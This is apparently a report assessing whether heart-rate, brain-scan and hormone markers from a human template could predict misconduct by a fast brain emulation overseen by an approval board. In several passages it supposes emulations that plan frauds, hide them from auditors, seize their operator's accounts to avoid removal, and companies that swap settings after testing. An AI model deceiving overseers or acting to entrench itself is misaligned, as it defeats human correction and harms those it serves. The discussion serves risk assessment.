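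Individual experiments had looked more promising. In one, five days of stimulation over the ventromedial prefrontal cortex made participants from forensic settings less aggressive when provoked. In another, stimulating the right side of the frontal lobe made people less aggressive after others had excluded them. But the average experiment had only 46 participants and about a one in three chance of detecting a real effect. More recently, *Dissociating prefrontal contribution to reactive and proactive aggression* (Gramegna, Barbieri and Bolognini, 2025) tested only 30 healthy adults.

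These results are weak evidence about the template's marker. Most of the 25 experiments targeted the outer or lower parts of the frontal lobes, and none targeted the anterior cingulate, which lies deep between the two halves of the brain. Current applied through the scalp also spreads over a wide area, and nobody can be sure that it strengthened the activity that matters. The interval runs from a modest reduction in aggression to a modest increase, so the experiments don't rule out a useful effect.

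### What the body might add to a decision

So far, this report has treated the body only as a place where the brain's activity shows up. The neurologist Antonio Damasio gave it a larger role in his somatic marker hypothesis, which he developed from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Many of them kept their intelligence and could explain what a sensible person would do, yet they made ruinous choices about money and other people. Damasio's "somatic markers" are bodily feelings that label options as good or bad. They are different from the markers in the template's file.

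When something bad happens, such as getting caught in a lie, the heart races and the stomach tightens. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex learns to connect that kind of situation with that bodily state. A similar situation later triggers a weaker version of the state, the brain senses the change in the body, and the resulting unease steers the person away before much conscious reasoning. Someone who lacked this unease might understand that fraud is wrong and still feel nothing holding him back.

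Damasio also proposed that, with experience, the brain can bypass the body and directly produce the pattern of activity that a racing heart and a tight stomach would have caused. The person then feels something like a gut reaction without any change in the body. If this "as-if" loop is enough on its own, a bodiless emulation might keep its template's conscience, but if the brain also needs real feedback from the body, the emulation could become reckless or callous even though every neuron was copied faithfully.

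Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested the hypothesis in the 1990s with a card game now known as the Iowa Gambling Task. Players choose cards from four decks. Two decks pay large rewards but lose money over time because of occasional large penalties, while the other two pay smaller rewards but make money overall. Healthy players gradually moved to the better decks, and their skin began to sweat slightly before they reached for a bad one. Patients with ventromedial damage sweated after a loss but not before a risky choice, and they kept choosing the bad decks. These results fit the hypothesis, but the healthy players may have sweated because they already knew a deck was bad, in which case the sweating did not guide their decision.

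### People with less bodily feedback

A better test is to give the same game to people whose brains receive less information from their bodies. North and O'Carroll (2001) did this in *Decision making in patients with spinal cord damage*, testing people with injuries high in the spinal cord, which keep much of the feeling below the neck from reaching the brain. They did about as well as people without an injury.

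*Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback of autonomic responses* (Heims et al., 2004) studied people with pure autonomic failure, a rare disease in which the nerves that control the heart, blood vessels and sweat glands degenerate. As a result, a fright no longer makes the heart race or the palms sweat. The patients showed no general impairment on the gambling task or on tests of social and emotional understanding.

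Both results are encouraging for a bodiless emulation. They are especially relevant to an emulation of an adult, because the patients had also grown up with working bodies and lost the feedback as adults. The brain it was copied from would have had decades to learn what fear and shame feel like, and the as-if loop could draw on that learning.

Neither group had lost all bodily feedback, though. A spinal injury leaves the vagus nerve intact, along with feeling from the face and the hormones in the blood. People with autonomic failure can still feel pain, hunger and their own breathing. An emulation with no body would lose all of these at once. No patient has ever been in that condition, or lived without bodily feedback for as many subjective years as a fast emulation could. If the as-if loop needs occasional correction from a real body, its patterns might slowly drift, and tests in the first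 week would not detect that.

The gambling task is also a poor measure of moral conduct, because a bad choice hurts only the player. Someone could choose cards well and still steal from other people without hesitation.

### The simulated body as a setting

Even if engineers leave out the body, the nerve fibres that used to carry signals from the heart and gut still end in the emulated brain, and the software has to supply some value for them. It could supply no signal, a constant signal or the output of a simulated body. With no signal from the heart, the brain might react as it would to a medical emergency. A constant signal would represent a body that stayed calm through threats, insults and temptations. Zanichelli and colleagues note that researchers disagree on whether a faithful emulation needs the whole body, and they say that only experiments can answer the question.

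Evidence from drugs that act on the body suggests that such settings could change behaviour. Beta-blockers, prescribed mainly for heart disease and high blood pressure, slow the heart by blocking the action of adrenaline and noradrenaline. In *Associations between β-blockers and psychiatric and behavioural outcomes*, Molero, Kaddoura and colleagues (2023) followed 1.4 million Swedes who took them between 2006 and 2013. They compared each person's time on the drug with their time off it, so stable differences between people, such as genes and upbringing, could not distort the result. During treatment, the rate of charges for violent crime was 13 percent lower (95 percent confidence interval 7 to 19 percent).

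If a slow heart caused violence, the drug should have increased it. The Swedish result therefore adds to the evidence that the template's slow pulse was not itself the problem. It also suggests that having a slow pulse at rest is different from having a pulse that does not speed up during an argument. The drug produces both effects, and preventing the increase during an argument may be what keeps some people from hitting somebody.

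But this was not a randomised trial, and people may start treatment when their lives are calmer, or change their drinking or other medicines at the same time. Almost 87 percent of the patients were 50 or older, and only 0.7 percent of the whole group faced a charge for violence, so the result may not apply to young men.

*Beta adrenergic blockade reduces utilitarian judgement* (Terbeck et al., 2013) reports a small placebo-controlled experiment in which healthy volunteers took a single dose of the beta-blocker propranolol and judged dilemmas such as whether to kill one innocent person to save five. The drug slowed their hearts. It also made them more likely to reject the harmful act, but only when the act was up close and personal. One might have expected the opposite from the somatic marker hypothesis, since dampening the body's alarm should have made the killing easier to accept.

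Neither study isolates the body's role, because propranolol also enters the brain and blocks noradrenaline there. Fat-soluble beta-blockers reach the brain easily, while water-soluble ones mostly stay out. About 79 percent of the Swedish patients took a fat-soluble type at some point, and 28 percent took a water-soluble one. A trial that randomly assigned people to one type or the other could help separate effects on the brain from effects on the rest of the body. Testosterone and cortisol pose the same problem, because they also act on both. An operator who changed the level of either hormone in an emulation would be altering the mind directly, so the board should treat those levels as part of what it approves.

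A company could abuse these settings by running the board's tests with a calm simulated body and then switching to a cheaper one, or to none, once the emulation went to work. The board could prevent this by approving the emulation only for use with the body it was tested with.

### Changing the body and the brain separately

Starting from the same saved state, an operator could change an emulation's heartbeat while holding the brain constant, or change one response in the cingulate while leaving everything else alone. Nobody can do either with a living man. Some copies would have a simulated pulse of 50 and others 80. Within each group, half would keep the template's weak response to errors and half would have a stronger one. The operator would then put all the copies through the same staged temptations and count how many did harm.

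If harm depends on the cingulate response but not on the pulse, the response is part of the cause and the pulse is only a sign. If it depends on neither, both are by-products, and editing them would not reduce harm. If the pulse matters only in copies with a weak cingulate response, the board would have to judge the two together.

Suppose that strengthening the response cuts the rate of harm from 6 percent to 3 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 750 independent trials with the weak response and 750 with the strong one. Each trial also uses one of the two pulse settings, so the same 1,500 trials would test an equally large effect of the pulse, as long as the two effects do not depend on each other. The result would hold only for this template, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment with emulations of many different people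 to find out whether the cingulate response matters in people generally.

The operator would also need a control similar to sham stimulation. Making the cingulate respond more strongly means altering a very large number of simulated connections, and an edit that large might change behaviour merely by disrupting the brain. Some copies should therefore receive an equally large edit in a region unrelated to errors or self-control. To test the body's role, some copies should have a fixed pulse and others a pulse that rises under stress, because the beta-blocker results suggest that the heart's reaction to stress may matter more than its resting rate.

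Three further groups of copies could test Damasio's as-if loop. The first would have a normal simulated body, the second would receive no bodily signals, and the third would receive no bodily signals and also have the loop blocked. If the first two groups behaved alike and the third became more willing to cheat a client, the loop in the second group's brains had been making up for the missing body. If the second group was more willing to cheat than the first, the loop was not enough, and a company could not leave out the body without changing the person.

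## Whether markers found in offenders predict the abuse of power

Even if experiments on copies showed that a weak cingulate response makes people more likely to do harm, the board would still need to know what kind of harm. Researchers have tested most markers against arrest, violence or childhood conduct problems, which leave countable records. The board fears something different, such as an emulation that plans a fraud for months, hides it from the auditors and uses the money to take control of the company that runs it. A marker could predict street crime fairly well but fail to predict that kind of fraud, or even indicate a lower risk of it.

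### What the studies counted

Some of the research that Allen reviews suggests that the impulsive half of the Psychopathy Checklist predicts reoffending better than the half about callous and manipulative traits. If so, researchers who choose markers by how well they predict rearrest will tend to pick markers of poor self-control, and someone with poor self-control is unlikely to keep a fraud secret for months.

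People convicted of financial crimes seem to have a different profile from other offenders. According to *The psychological profile of white collar offenders* (2012), their files showed less of a criminal lifestyle than those of other offenders of similar age and ethnicity, but they scored higher on some measures of psychopathic traits.

The usefulness of heart rate as a marker also depends on which outcome researchers measure. *Born this way?* notes that the results in Portnoy and Farrington's 114 studies varied significantly depending on whether the outcome was offending, violence, aggression or psychopathy. Lorber's earlier meta-analysis found no significant effect of heart rate, at rest or under stress, when it separated aggression from psychopathy.

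In the Brazilian cohort that Murray and colleagues followed, a slow pulse also predicted nonviolent crime in young men. *Cardiac Autonomic Function and Psychological Characteristics of Heterosexual Female Perpetrators* reports that men who assault their partners, especially the most violent, tend to have slow resting pulses. It also reports that the most violent men's hearts speed up less than other men's when a couple discusses a conflict. Domestic abuse resembles the board's problem in that the abuser often has power over the victim and few witnesses. But it is still violence, so findings about it are weak evidence of whether a man would falsify accounts.

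### Psychopaths without convictions

A better test would compare convicted manipulative people with equally manipulative people who have no convictions. *Autonomic stress reactivity and executive functions in successful and unsuccessful criminal psychopaths* (Ishikawa, 2001) compared 16 convicted psychopaths, 13 unconvicted ones and 26 controls. The researchers recruited participants from temporary employment agencies, where they expected to find more psychopaths than elsewhere. They identified psychopaths with the Psychopathy Checklist and checked official records for convictions.

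During an emotionally stressful task, the convicted psychopaths' hearts responded less than the controls' did, as studies in prisons usually find. The unconvicted psychopaths' hearts responded more than the convicted group's and, if anything, more than the controls'. The unconvicted group also did better than both other groups at sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. *Successful and Unsuccessful Psychopaths* (Gao and Raine, 2010) suggests that a strong bodily reaction to danger and a good ability to plan may help some psychopaths avoid getting caught while still harming people in less obvious ways. If so, weak reactivity is partly a marker of getting caught.

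With groups of 13 and 16, an observed difference has to be about 0.75 standard deviations to be statistically significant. Suppose the true differences were that large, with convicted psychopaths 0.75 standard deviations below ordinary people in reactivity and unconvicted ones 0.75 above. If reactivity followed a bell curve with the same spread in each group, a rule that flagged the least reactive tenth of ordinary people would flag 30 percent of the convicted psychopaths and 2 percent of the unconvicted ones. A board that used the rule would be less likely to stop an unconvicted psychopath than an ordinary applicant.

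The true differences are probably smaller. A study this small can detect only large differences, so those that reach significance tend to be overestimates. It also measured how the heart reacts to stress, whereas the template's file records his pulse at rest. Having no convictions also does not show that someone is a skilled criminal, and some of the "successful" psychopaths in such studies may have escaped conviction by luck. When Widom advertised in Boston in the 1970s for "charming, aggressive, carefree people who are impulsively irresponsible", 64 percent of the 28 men in the final sample had been arrested as adults, but only 18 percent had been convicted.

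Follow-up studies by the same research group are consistent with Ishikawa's result. In the same volunteers, only the convicted psychopaths had less grey matter in the prefrontal cortex and a smaller amygdala. In a new sample of 68 people, only the convicted psychopaths showed a weaker P300, an electrical brain response to a notable sound or sight.

Other studies have found less contrast. Gao and Raine describe a study by Iria and Barbosa in which 22 criminal and 16 non-criminal psychopaths were equally poor at recognising fear in faces. Another study, of 353 male twins from the general population, found that the more fearless and dominant men had weaker skin responses to unpleasant pictures, much as psychopathic prisoners do. But the researchers did not check court records, so convicted men could account for some of that result.

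*Mapping current research on biomarkers associated with the diagnosis of pedophilia* describes a German study closer to the template's brain scan. Gibbels and colleagues gave a task much like the New Mexico one to 23 unconvicted and 38 convicted men who had sexually offended against children. Both groups activated the anterior cingulate when they successfully held back a response, with no difference between them. This is only a partial test, because the template's marker is the response to errors, but it gives no sign that cingulate activity differs between offenders who are caught and those who are not.

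The choice of stress test may explain some of the disagreement. *Associations between ANS activity and psychopathic traits* randomly assigned people either to wait for a blast of noise or to give a stressful speech. The relation between bodily reactions and psychopathic traits varied with the task, the bodily measure and the questionnaire.

The evidence is too weak to show that the marker reverses in people who avoid conviction, so the board should not treat a strong stress response as a warning. But the evidence is a reason not to be reassured by a normal response.

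### Fraud and the frontal lobes

Adrian Raine, who also led the Pittsburgh study of heart rate, has looked for markers of white-collar crime. In 2012 his group compared 21 white-collar criminals with 21 other offenders of the same age, sex, ethnicity and general level of offending. *The analysis of the prefrontal cortex and its facilitator role of violence*, a review of brain-imaging studies, reports that the participants averaged about 30 years old and that the white-collar group had a thicker cortex in several areas. These included part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, where damage is associated with indifference to moral rules. The white-collar group also did better on tests of planning and mental flexibility, and their skin responded more strongly to new stimuli.

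All these differences are the opposite of what is usually found in offenders, but the comparison group were also offenders. If ordinary offenders have weak skin responses and white-collar criminals have normal ones, the white-collar group will show stronger responses even though it does not differ from honest people. The result therefore suggests that white-collar criminals lack the usual markers, but it does not show that the markers are reversed in them.

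*Increased Frontal Lobe Volume as a Neural Correlate of Gray-Collar Offending* (Ling, Raine and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to testing for a reversal. The study compared frontal lobe volume with "gray-collar" crimes, such as embezzlement, theft from an employer, insurance fraud and tax evasion, among 129 men from the general community. Men with larger frontal lobes had committed more of these crimes. After the researchers adjusted for age, ethnicity, intelligence, whole-brain volume and ordinary crime, frontal lobe volume explained 4.6 percent of the variation, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.21. The link was specific to the anterior cingulate and the upper part of the frontal lobes.

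If this result is correct, a man whose scan looked healthy by the standards of prison research could be slightly more likely than average to embezzle. However, a region's volume is different from its response to errors, so the same man could have a large cingulate that responds weakly to errors. The study comes from the same research group as the first, so it is not an independent replication. Cheating on an insurance claim also requires little skill or power.

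*An investigation of the relationship between psychopathy and greater gray matter density* discusses a similar idea, that some people with psychopathic tendencies have a compensating ability that lets them override their antisocial impulses. The board would need to know whether such a man overrides his impulses because he has learned to behave well or because he is waiting for a better opportunity, and it cannot learn this from his brain volume.

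### Low reactivity in bomb-disposal operators

While the previous examples concern people who do harm without showing the usual markers, people admired for their conduct sometimes show a marker associated with crime. Between 1969 and 1981, 17 of the British army's bomb-disposal operators in Northern Ireland were killed, and about one in four of all the operators received a decoration for gallantry.

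In *Development of Courage in Military Personnel*, Rachman (1982) compared decorated operators with equally competent undecorated colleagues. The men had to make difficult judgments under threat of an electric shock. The groups' heart rates were similar in the first two stages of the test, but the decorated men's were lower in the two hardest stages. Both groups reported little apprehension and no anxiety, so the decorated men were not just hiding their fear better. The undecorated operators' heart rates rose less than those of civilians.

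Rachman leaves open whether these men were calm because of their training, their temperament or both. He defines courage as carrying on despite fear and fearlessness as feeling little fear, so by his definition the decorated operators were fearless.

A later study, Rachman (1990), *Second Year Report*, is more useful for prediction because it tested bomb-disposal operators before a tour of duty. Twenty-eight operators took a laboratory stress test, and 19 had completed the tour when he wrote. He identified two men as probably courageous because they had low heart rates and reported little anxiety, and both received excellent reports from their officers. Of the four men with high scores on both measures, two performed below average, one failed the training course and one was excellent. The two men who won decorations had self-reported anxiety scores of 58 and 59, against a group average of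 147.5, and their heart rates had stayed comparatively low.

Rachman presents this as a preliminary analysis, and six men are far too few to estimate how well the test predicts anything. The classification also combined heart rate with reported anxiety, so the results do not show what heart rate alone would have predicted. Still, they support the earlier suggestion that fearlessness can serve very different ends. Low reactivity looks like a defect in prison studies, which compare offenders with other people, but like an asset in an army unit that has already excluded unstable and unreliable men.

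None of this shows that fearless operators are honest, because nobody tested their honesty. The board would learn more about the template's honesty from how he had treated people than from measurements of his heart.

### A larger test of the cingulate result

Allen further tested the finding about the template's cingulate response, though still among offenders, using the same letter task with 290 men and 248 women from two New Mexico prisons. Over a follow-up averaging about five years after release, 47 percent had at least one new felony arrest.

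After Allen controlled for age and psychopathy scores, the men's cingulate activity did not significantly predict rearrest within four years, whether for felonies overall, nonviolent felonies or violent felonies. Over the longer follow-up, men with low activity were 1.27 times as likely to be rearrested for violence (p = 0.082). That analysis included new arrest data from men in the original study, so it was not a fully independent test.

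Among the women, cingulate activity did predict nonviolent rearrest, but in the opposite direction, as those with a stronger response to their errors were more likely to be rearrested. The reversal may be real, since Allen points to earlier research in which this response was also related to impulsiveness in opposite directions in men and women. If it is, the board would need to know the template's sex before it could tell whether a weak response indicated higher or lower risk.

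Allen's tests were one-tailed, meaning that they looked for an effect in only one direction. When an effect is in that direction, the p-value is about half what an ordinary two-sided test would give. The women's result within four years had p = 0.046, which would rise to about 0.09 in a two-sided test and no longer be significant. The longer-term result for women would still be significant, at about 0.04, but Allen ran many tests, and one or two could reach that level by luck.

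Even where cingulate activity predicted something, it added little. For nonviolent rearrest in women, including it raised the AUC from 0.681 to 0.695. Given a hundred pairs, each with one woman who was rearrested and one who was not, the model would rank one or two more pairs correctly. The gain had been larger in 91 men from the original study. Adding the cingulate response and a measure of how closely cingulate activity follows activity in the insula, another region involved in detecting important events, had raised the AUC from 0.682 to 0.748. Such gains often shrink when researchers test new people. Allen also cites a separate study by Zijlmans and colleagues, in which the cingulate response alone did not predict rearrest in 127 men.

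Allen describes the support as modest and warns against overinterpreting it. The most relevant result for a male template who would handle money is the one for nonviolent felonies in men, and the original finding for that group did not replicate. The board should therefore give the cingulate entry in his file very little weight, regardless of how emulation affects the marker.

### Better surroundings, better markers

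Most volunteers for scanning would probably not be prisoners, and the heart-rate marker is weaker in a mixed group. Raine and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found d = −0.33 in studies that compared antisocial people with controls, but only −0.14 in studies of the whole range of behaviour. A difference of 0.14 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.54.

Raine's "social push" hypothesis suggests that a marker might nevertheless predict antisocial behavior better among people from fortunate backgrounds. Poverty, neglect and criminal friends push many children toward crime, including children with no biological predisposition. Biology may explain more of the antisocial behavior of people from safe and comfortable homes, where these pressures are weaker.

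A marker can predict antisocial conduct better in one community than in another simply because other causes vary less there. Suppose a marker accounts for 4 percent of the variation in antisocial conduct and everything else accounts for 96 percent. In a community where everything else contributes half as much variation, the marker accounts for nearly 8 percent, although its own effect is no larger. It would still be a weak predictor.

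The best-known evidence comes from a study of English schoolboys that Raine and Venables published in 1981. The boys heard a tone followed by an unpleasant noise, and the researchers measured whether their skin began to respond to the tone. Antisocial boys learned the connection poorly if they came from higher social classes but well if they came from lower ones. Raine suggests that a child who learns easily from the people around him will pick up antisocial habits if those people are antisocial.

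Zijlmans, Marhe and colleagues (2021), in *No Association Between Autonomic Functioning and Psychopathy and Aggression*, measured heart rate, skin conductance and two other bodily signals in 112 young men with multiple social and personal problems. None of the four was related to psychopathic traits or aggression. The hypothesis would predict this result in men with such troubled lives, but so would the simpler explanation that the markers are weak in all groups.

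Some evidence contradicts the hypothesis. In Farrington's long-running study of London boys, those with a slow pulse were more likely to become violent adults if they also came from large families or got on badly with their parents. A bad environment seems to have made the marker more informative in that study.

Even if Raine is right, it is unclear which surroundings should count for an emulation. The template may have grown up in a kind family in a quiet town, which would make his pulse more informative about his own conduct. But the emulation might work for an operator who threatens to delete it whenever profits fall. Under the hypothesis, that strong push toward misconduct should make the marker less informative about the emulation's conduct.

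### Experiments with power

Prison studies measure people who have little power, but in laboratory experiments researchers can give people some power and observe how they use it. These experiments provide the first real data on the forum comment's claim that people stop being friendly when they no longer need others' cooperation.

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone*, put participants in charge of dividing real money between themselves and their followers. Leaders could make a choice that benefited the whole group, or take more for themselves and reduce the group's total. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders behaved worse when they had more followers and more options. In the second, with 240 participants, the researchers also measured testosterone before the game and followed the leaders' choices over time. Corruption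 was highest among leaders with both high power and high testosterone. People who scored high on honesty behaved better at the start, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power as the game went on.

This is the closest human evidence to the board's question, because a biological measurement helped to predict the misuse of power. If testosterone matters mainly when somebody has power, a study of people without any could find no effect and lead researchers to wrongly dismiss the marker. An emulation's testosterone level is a setting, however, so a blood test from the template's lifetime would show a level that his emulation might never have.

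DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They first measured moral identity, the degree to which a person sees qualities such as fairness and compassion as central to who he is. In their laboratory experiment, some students wrote about a time when they had felt powerful, and others wrote about an ordinary day. Each then decided how many points, up to ten, to take from a pool shared with other people. More points meant a better chance of winning a $100 lottery, but the pool would run out if everyone took too many. Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Of the students who had written about power, those with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 points and those with a strong one took about 5.5.

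So power may bring out differences hidden in ordinary life. A good measure of disposition would then predict more about an emulation with great power than about its template, which is the opposite of what the critic expects. The experiment used a questionnaire, though, and a manipulative volunteer could fake the answers. Nobody knows whether a slow pulse or a weak cingulate response would separate the two groups of students in the same way.

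The two studies also differ on whether good character lasts. Honest leaders in the first experiment gave in to temptation over repeated decisions. The students in the second made only one choice, and someone who resists temptation once may not keep resisting it.

In both cases the stakes were tiny compared with an emulation's. A student who took 7.5 points gained a slightly better chance at $100, and a leader who underpaid his followers went home with a little more cash. Neither had to hide anything from an auditor, and neither could use what he took to stop others from removing him. Their power was brief or imaginary and ended when they left the room, whereas an emulation that took control of its operator's accounts might keep its power for good. Some people who would cheat for pocket money would be too frightened to attempt that. Others might ignore the small prize and wait for the large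 one, and a laboratory game is least likely to expose them.

### Who would volunteer

Findings about the markers in ordinary people would apply to emulated minds only if ordinary people volunteered for emulation. Laakasuo and colleagues (2021), in *The Dark Path to Eternal Life*, surveyed 1,007 people about their attitudes to mind uploading. Those who scored higher on Machiavellianism, a tendency to use and deceive other people for personal gain, approved of the technology more. Psychopathy was not associated with approval.

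This does not necessarily mean that schemers would volunteer first, because people can approve of a technology without being willing to let a laboratory slice up their brains. A company would also choose among its volunteers, and its selection could screen out schemers or favour them, since skilled manipulators usually interview well.

A small difference in attitudes would still matter if it carried over to volunteering. If volunteers scored 0.2 standard deviations higher on Machiavellianism than the public, and scores followed a bell curve, about 7.4 percent of volunteers would score above a level that 5 percent of the public exceeds. This would raise the risk for the whole group without showing which volunteers were responsible.

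The pulse and the letter task may partly detect the impulsiveness and weak response to fear found in psychopathy. They could miss Machiavellianism, which involves patience and calculation, because a schemer might have an ordinary pulse and notice every mistake he made.

### A study of people with real power

To learn whether a marker predicts the conduct the board fears, researchers would need to test it on capable people with real authority and detect misconduct that nobody had noticed. They could measure resting pulse, stress reactivity and the cingulate response in people about to become fund managers, procurement officials or senior police officers. Some years later, forensic accountants would examine the conduct of every participant, or of a random sample, because auditing only suspects would again select for people who get caught.

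Such a study would have to be much larger than Ishikawa's, which included 13 unconvicted psychopaths. Suppose the audits found serious, planned misconduct in 5 percent of participants, and the marker differed between them and the rest by d = 0.20. Researchers would need about 4,100 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the audits found such misconduct in only 1 percent, they would need about 20,000.

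The researchers should also state in advance which direction they expect, since there are now published reasons to expect either. If low stress reactivity was associated with more undetected fraud, the prison findings would have passed their most relevant test so far. If high reactivity was, Gao and Raine's account would be strongly supported, and the board would have to treat high reactivity in the file as the warning sign instead of low.

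Accountants would miss some of the best-hidden frauds, so the researchers might add staged opportunities to steal, like those some police forces use to test their officers. They would also have to persuade people to take part, and those who planned to abuse their positions would have the most reason to refuse. A promise to keep the results from employers might not reassure them.

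## How speed and copying change what a prediction means

A long follow-up of fund managers would give the board a rate, such as the share who commit a serious fraud in each year of work. Before applying that rate to the emulation, the board would have to decide whether to count calendar years or subjective years. Hanson expects emulations to typically run at a thousand times human speed. At that speed, a follow-up of four subjective years would take about 35 hours, and one calendar year would contain 1,000 subjective years.

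Suppose a fund manager has a 1 percent chance of committing fraud in any given year, and an emulation of the manager, running 1,000 times faster, has the same chance in each subjective year. The probability that the emulation commits no fraud for a whole calendar year is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The chance that it has committed fraud reaches one half after 69 subjective years, which is about 25 calendar days.

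A marker would make little difference over such a span. If a reassuring file meant the emulation's risk was half as high, the probability of a fraud within the calendar year would be 99.3 percent instead of 99.996 percent. That probability would reach one half after about 50 days instead of 25.

This calculation assumes that risk builds up with subjective time, which depends on the job. Human clients send the same number of deposits each day however fast the emulation thinks. If its temptations come from those deposits, the board should count risk per deposit, and extra speed adds only waiting time. If the emulation trades with other fast emulations, its opportunities grow with its speed. Even with human clients, a fast emulation would have 2.7 subjective years between daily audits to plan how to hide a theft.

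### Why the risk would not stay constant

The rate of human offending varies over time. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 24 States in 2008* (2021), police arrested about 66 percent of released prisoners within three years and 82 percent within ten. Among those not yet rearrested, the yearly risk of arrest averaged about 30 percent in the first three years and about 9 percent in the next seven. If the early risk had continued, police would have arrested about 97 percent within ten years.

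Some of those people may have changed, but the rate would fall even if nobody did. Suppose 10 percent of emulations have a 9.1 percent risk of fraud per subjective year and the other 90 percent have a risk of 0.1 percent. The average is 1 percent, as before. After 50 subjective years, nearly all of the riskier group have committed a fraud, and the average risk among emulations that still have clean records is 0.11 percent. Within 100 subjective years, about 19 percent of all emulations commit a fraud, compared with 63 percent if everyone had the same 1 percent risk.

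Half of the riskier group would commit their first fraud within about seven subjective years, or less than three days of clock time. If the board can supervise closely for only a short time, it should start on the first morning. This pattern would not hold for a patient schemer who waits for a larger gain.

*Life-Course Desisters?* describes arguably the longest study of crime, which followed delinquent boys from age 7 to age 70. Crime eventually declined in every group of offenders, and neither childhood characteristics nor family background predicted the long-term course of a man's offending. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would live through those 63 years in its first 23 days, so a forecast for the rest of its first calendar year would have no human data behind it.

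Hanson doubts that an emulation could keep working that long. He expects minds to become inflexible as they adapt to particular surroundings, so that within "a subjective few centuries" they can no longer compete with younger ones and have to retire. Three subjective centuries would take about 110 days. Nobody knows whether a mind that became inflexible would also become more honest or less.

### Which kind of ageing lowers crime

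Offending rises through adolescence, peaks around the late teens, and then declines. The decline could come from accumulated experience or from brain ageing, and the two need not happen together in an emulation. After one week at a thousand times human speed, an emulation has 19 more years of experience, but its simulated brain has aged only if the engineers programmed it to.

An emulation's long-term risk depends heavily on why misconduct declines with age. Suppose a man of 25 has a 2 percent risk of serious misconduct per year, and the risk halves with every ten years of age. If experience causes the decline, his emulation's risk halves every ten subjective years, and its total chance of serious misconduct is about 25 percent, even over a thousand subjective years. If ageing of the brain causes the decline and engineers keep the emulated brain at age 25, the risk stays at 2 percent per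 subjective year. The total chance then passes 50 percent after 34 subjective years, which take less than two calendar weeks, and approaches certainty within a calendar year.

Criminologists have argued about the cause of the age-crime curve since the 1980s. *Examining the stability and change in age-crime relation in South Korea, 1980–2019* describes Hirschi and Gottfredson's view that the curve has the same shape everywhere and that age affects crime directly, presumably through biological maturation. *Rethinking one of criminology’s ‘brute facts’* recounts that their critics pointed to differences between countries, between periods and between men and women.

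A natural experiment in Denmark offers better evidence than the shape of the curve. Danish children normally start school in the year they turn seven, so a child born in late December typically starts a year younger than one born a few days later in January. Landersø, Nielsen and Simonsen used this rule in *School Starting Age and the Crime-Age Profile* (2015) to compare children of almost the same age who were at different stages of life. Starting school later made young people less likely to commit crimes. For boys, it reduced criminal charges up to age 19, mainly for property crime, and the effect began to fade in their twenties.

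Biological age therefore cannot be the only cause of the curve. But the experiment covers the years around the peak, and the board is more interested in the long decline afterward. Part of the effect may also come from teenagers having less time for crime while in school. Landersø and colleagues cite a study from North Carolina in which starting school later reduced juvenile delinquency but increased serious crime in adulthood, although different school-leaving rules there complicate the comparison.

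### What the brain-ageing study measured

*Age of gray matters* used a statistical method to break down brain scans of 1,332 male offenders, aged 12 to 65, into patterns of grey matter that vary together. Nineteen patterns of volume accounted for 68 percent of the variation in the offenders' ages, and 19 patterns of density accounted for 71 percent. The researchers then looked for the same patterns in 93 of the 96 men from the original New Mexico study of rearrest, whom they had followed for 22 months on average.

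Seven of the patterns helped to distinguish the men who were rearrested from those who were not. The two volume patterns accounted for 12.5 percent of the variation in the timing of rearrest and the five density patterns for 17 percent, compared with 3.2 percent for age. This comparison is biased towards the brain measures because the researchers used the same 93 men to choose the seven patterns and to test them, an advantage that age did not have.

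The results also don't show that an ageing brain makes men safer, although older men were less likely to be rearrested. Less grey matter in the inferior temporal gyrus, on the lower side of the brain, was a sign of greater age, yet the men who were rearrested had less of it than those who weren't.

Something besides these patterns may also matter. In a model that included psychopathy scores, drug and alcohol problems and the cingulate response, each extra year of age went with a 4 percent lower risk of rearrest at any moment. When the researchers added the two volume patterns, the figure rose to 7 percent. So among men with the same grey matter in those regions, the older ones still had a lower risk of rearrest. Experience could explain this, but so could brain changes that the scans did not capture, and 93 men are too few to settle it.

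The patterns may not measure ageing at all. *Stable individual differences dominate adult brain volume variation until later life* (Grødem, Vidal-Pineiro and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,520 scans of 8,311 healthy adults, many of them scanned more than once. Before age 60, differences in the size of most brain structures almost entirely reflected lasting differences already present in young adulthood. Even at 80, different rates of change accounted for at most half of the variation. Grødem and colleagues conclude that current "brain age" estimates are unlikely to detect who is ageing faster. *Individual variations in ‘brain age’ relate to early-life factors* (Vidal-Pineiro, Wang and colleagues, 2021) had reached a similar conclusion. The 93 men were between 20 and 52, so their scans probably reflected long-standing differences between their brains more than how far each had aged.

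Other studies of brain age disagree about the direction of the link with antisocial conduct. *Brain Age in Conduct Disorder* (Dugré, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,119 young people who persistently broke rules and violated other people's rights with 1,183 who did not. The researchers had predicted that the first group's brains would look younger, but they looked about half a year older, and this difference appeared only in those whose problems had begun at age ten or later. *The age of violence* (Tesli, Bell and colleagues, 2022) found no clear difference between 20 violent prisoners without psychosis and matched controls. Among 32 violent offenders with and without psychosis, those with higher psychopathy scores had younger-looking brains.

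The board therefore has no good reason to assume that an emulation will either become safer with subjective age or stay as risky as its template was when scanned. It should also ask whether the engineers repaired anything. Hanson expects companies to scan people at the peak of their careers first and younger people later, but this template died before his scan, perhaps at 80. A company might restore the quick reactions he had at 25, and if brain ageing had calmed him, the repair could reverse that effect.

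### One mistake, a thousand times

Copying one person many times makes the number of dangerous emulations harder to predict. Suppose 5 percent of templates have a dangerous disposition that the screening missed. If a company emulates 1,000 different people, about 50 of the emulations will be dangerous. If it makes 1,000 copies of one person, there is a 5 percent chance that all of them are dangerous and a 95 percent chance that none are. The expected number is 50 in both cases, but the standard deviation is about 7 in the first and about 218 in the second.

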